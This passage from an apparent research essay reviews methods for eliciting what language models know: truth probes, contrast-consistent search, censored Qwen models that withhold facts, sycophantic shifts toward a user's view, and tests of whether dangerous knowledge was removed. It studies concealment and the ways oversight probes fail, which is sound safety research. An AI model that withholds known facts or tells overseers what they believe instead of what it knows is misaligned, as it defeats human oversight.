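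Some of those facts could be guessed, such as that people use candles to remember the protests, but guessing is unlikely to explain such a large rise. The result also doesn't show that the model intends to deceive anyone. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, so part of the gain may come from disrupting what the model learned in censorship training.

### Why a method may not carry over

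Thinking helped models recover many encoded facts in the study by Calderon and colleagues, but turning it on in the censored Qwen models did not significantly change their honesty. Extra computation can help a model retrieve a fact, but it doesn't remove a learned tendency to withhold facts.

Asking a model to check its own answer has the opposite pattern: it works on the censored models but fails on the Volvo question. When Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own replies as if another model had written them, the models identified false replies almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini did. On the Volvo question, Gemma rated "BMW" as slightly more likely to be correct than "Volvo". A request for honesty can't correct that error either, because the model rates the competitor higher.

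For a similar reason, probes that succeed on Bob's mistakes may not work on failed recall. Mallen and colleagues changed what the model outputs after seeing a name, and the correct answer could still form in the middle layers, whereas in a recall error it may never form. Their experiments included questions about capitals, but truthful and untruthful performance differed so little on these (0.93 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) that the share of the gap recovered means very little.

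### Searching for truth without labels

Training a probe usually requires statements that people have labeled true or false, and no such labels exist for questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to remove the need for labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

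It starts with a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?". The model reads each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and the researchers record its internal state each time. They subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then turns the two states into *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, the probabilities that "Yes" and "No" are correct. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

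*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalizes a probe that always gives 0.5, which would make the first term zero. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a probe that gives 0.5 for both. To answer the question, the method averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. Here the average is 0.85, so the answer is yes.

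Across five models and ten datasets, Burns and colleagues' method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this result depends largely on one model.

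The loss doesn't depend on which answers are true, however. Swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ in the example leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the answer to no. The same swap can be made on any set of questions, so a probe can give any pattern of answers with the same loss. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions has a probe with the lowest possible loss. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a weighted sum can express it, so they tested what training finds.

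Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. The probes' accuracy at judging whether the reviews were positive fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, probes tended to predict her opinion, though they acknowledge that the probes might instead have learned whether her word matched the proposed answer. A standard method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the states vary most made similar predictions. The consistency requirement therefore seems to contribute little, and the probe mostly finds whatever feature is most prominent.

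A probe that tracks Alice's opinion would be a human simulator, reporting what a person believes instead of what the model knows. Stricter consistency rules wouldn't exclude it, because a person's beliefs about a set of questions are usually consistent too. They wouldn't exclude a mistaken association either, since a probe that treats Sydney as Australia's capital can also reject every statement that Sydney isn't the capital.

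Newer methods have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that did no better than guessing when the "right" label was a private preference for poems about the sun, which the model could not infer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods on political statements. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, all but one type of method tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

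### What truth probes pick up

Probes trained with labels do much better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements also work on question answering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth, including definitions and facts about fictional worlds, and found that a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

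The same probes scored about 0.55, close to chance, when the model changed its answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked science questions twice, the second time adding a claim that the user was an expert and favoured a particular answer. This case most resembles the human simulator, since the output follows what a person believes. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did detect these cases, so the model's activations contained the information. But training that probe requires already knowing when the model is deferring to the user, which is what the probe is meant to detect.

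A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Probes in layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on statements of that form but misclassified almost every negated statement. Probes from the middle layers handled both. They were reliable mainly when the model had to recall facts, and much less so when it had to count or calculate. This is a problem for the SmartVault, where the predictor has to work out what will happen.

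Other failures suggest that probes partly measure something that usually accompanies truth. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes with only two categories, true and false, often assign one of them with high confidence to statements that are neither. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests statements that look less and less like training text and concludes that truth representations depend on superficial resemblance to that text. There is another hint in the role-play study, where the outdated claims (false statements that many people once believed) scored 0.43 after fine-tuning. They must therefore have scored about 0.38 before it, which is already more than a third of the way towards true.

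### When a probe and an output disagree

When a probe is right and the output is wrong, the model is not necessarily lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) sorted such disagreements by how confident the probe and the output were. In a confabulation, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. (Kim and colleagues use the word differently, for errors that no rewording corrects.) Heterogeneity means that the probe and the output do better on different questions. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks and reserve it for cases where the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.

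They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions with two options (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK). These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

CREAK was the only dataset with many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on it. On the other datasets, most disagreements occurred when either the probe or the model's output had low confidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that most mismatches come from different prediction pathways rather than an intent to produce false output.

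The CREAK results don't undermine that conclusion. The model's outputs were at chance on CREAK, so the prompt probably failed to get the model to judge the claims. Much of the probe's advantage also came from training on labelled examples. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on such examples, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK.

The evidence for separate pathways is weaker, because averaging two estimates improves accuracy whenever their errors partly differ, even if both are noisy and based on the same information. A better argument is that the probe, like the one in the Volvo study, reads a state in which the model has already seen the answer.

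Neither model had any training that would reward concealment, so the absence of intent in them is weak evidence about the censored Qwen models. Liu and colleagues note that even a large number of "deception" cases would not have shown intent. Failed recall could equally produce a confidently wrong output alongside a confidently right probe.

### Can a probe report what the model fails to say?

The case for using probes to find missing facts has four premises:

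1. The model has encoded the fact, even though it outputs a competitor.
2. Its internal states differ between true and false statements, at least for facts that people can check.
3. A probe trained on such facts learns that difference and not something that usually accompanies it.
4. The difference is still there, and points the right way, for facts the model gets wrong.

If all four premises hold, a probe that rejects "Sydney" and favours "Canberra" is good evidence that the capital is Canberra. According to Calderon and colleagues, the first premise is often true of frontier models, although it needs checking for each fact. The evidence for the second is strong. The third is doubtful because of Alice's opinion and the outdated claims.

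The fourth is the weakest, because most tests of truth probes use easy statements and reveal little about how probes handle facts that a model misremembers. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how probes could fail on such facts. They train a toy transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so telling true from false helps it predict what follows. The model first memorises individual facts and only later learns to separate true statements from false ones. If real models judge statements by comparing them with what they have memorised, a strong enough false association will count as true. A probe would then label Sydney as true for the same reason that the model outputs it.

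The errors that Cheang and colleagues traced to strong associations fit this worry, since probes can hardly detect them. An overall score can hide the problem. On LLaMA-3-8B, where associated errors made up 16% of the total, a single probe that matched the best score on each group would score about 0.89 overall (0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93), despite scoring only 0.69 on associated errors. Adding associated errors to the training data doesn't solve the problem, since a probe trained on a mixture scored about 0.8 on the other errors, down from about 0.9.

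Probes did better on the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues collected, where the models had encoded the right answers. A probe may be able to classify a strong competing answer as false when the right answer is also in the weights, and classify it as true only when nothing in the weights contradicts it. To test this, researchers could divide associated errors by whether the model can produce the right answer in a richer context, and score the probe on each group.

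### Testing what a model knows

A wrong answer to one question is poor evidence that a model lacks a fact, as the recall failures on WikiProfile show. This matters most when a developer wants to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, or that training has removed it.

According to *Leak@k* (2025), most tests of whether knowledge has been removed from a model use greedy decoding, which can miss answers that sampling finds. Sampling one unlikely token can be enough to bring out the answer. In one of the paper's examples, sampling the first token of a sensitive answer made the rest much more likely.

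Sampling alone isn't enough, because it may not undo concealment or bring out an answer that needs a cue. Casademunt and colleagues also found that the same technique can succeed in one setting and fail in another. Having the model complete the user's side of the conversation had exposed hidden information in earlier studies, but it made the censored models' answers less honest. The failure of one technique is therefore weak evidence about whether others would work.

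A convincing test would combine repeated sampling, different wordings, relevant context and some fine-tuning on unrelated material. This fine-tuning is especially informative because it can't teach the model the missing facts. The tester should also run everything on a comparable model that was never trained on those facts. Otherwise a lucky guess, or an answer given away by the context, could be mistaken for leftover knowledge.

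Probes also need to be checked. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for errors that come from strong associations. These errors are more common for well-known subjects, so they may be common in everyday use. They also recommend combining probes with outside fact-checking. Fact-checking is sensible for questions about capitals, but it can't help with the SmartVault, where people want a reporter because they have no other way to check. Canavan and colleagues warn that in such cases a method's failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.
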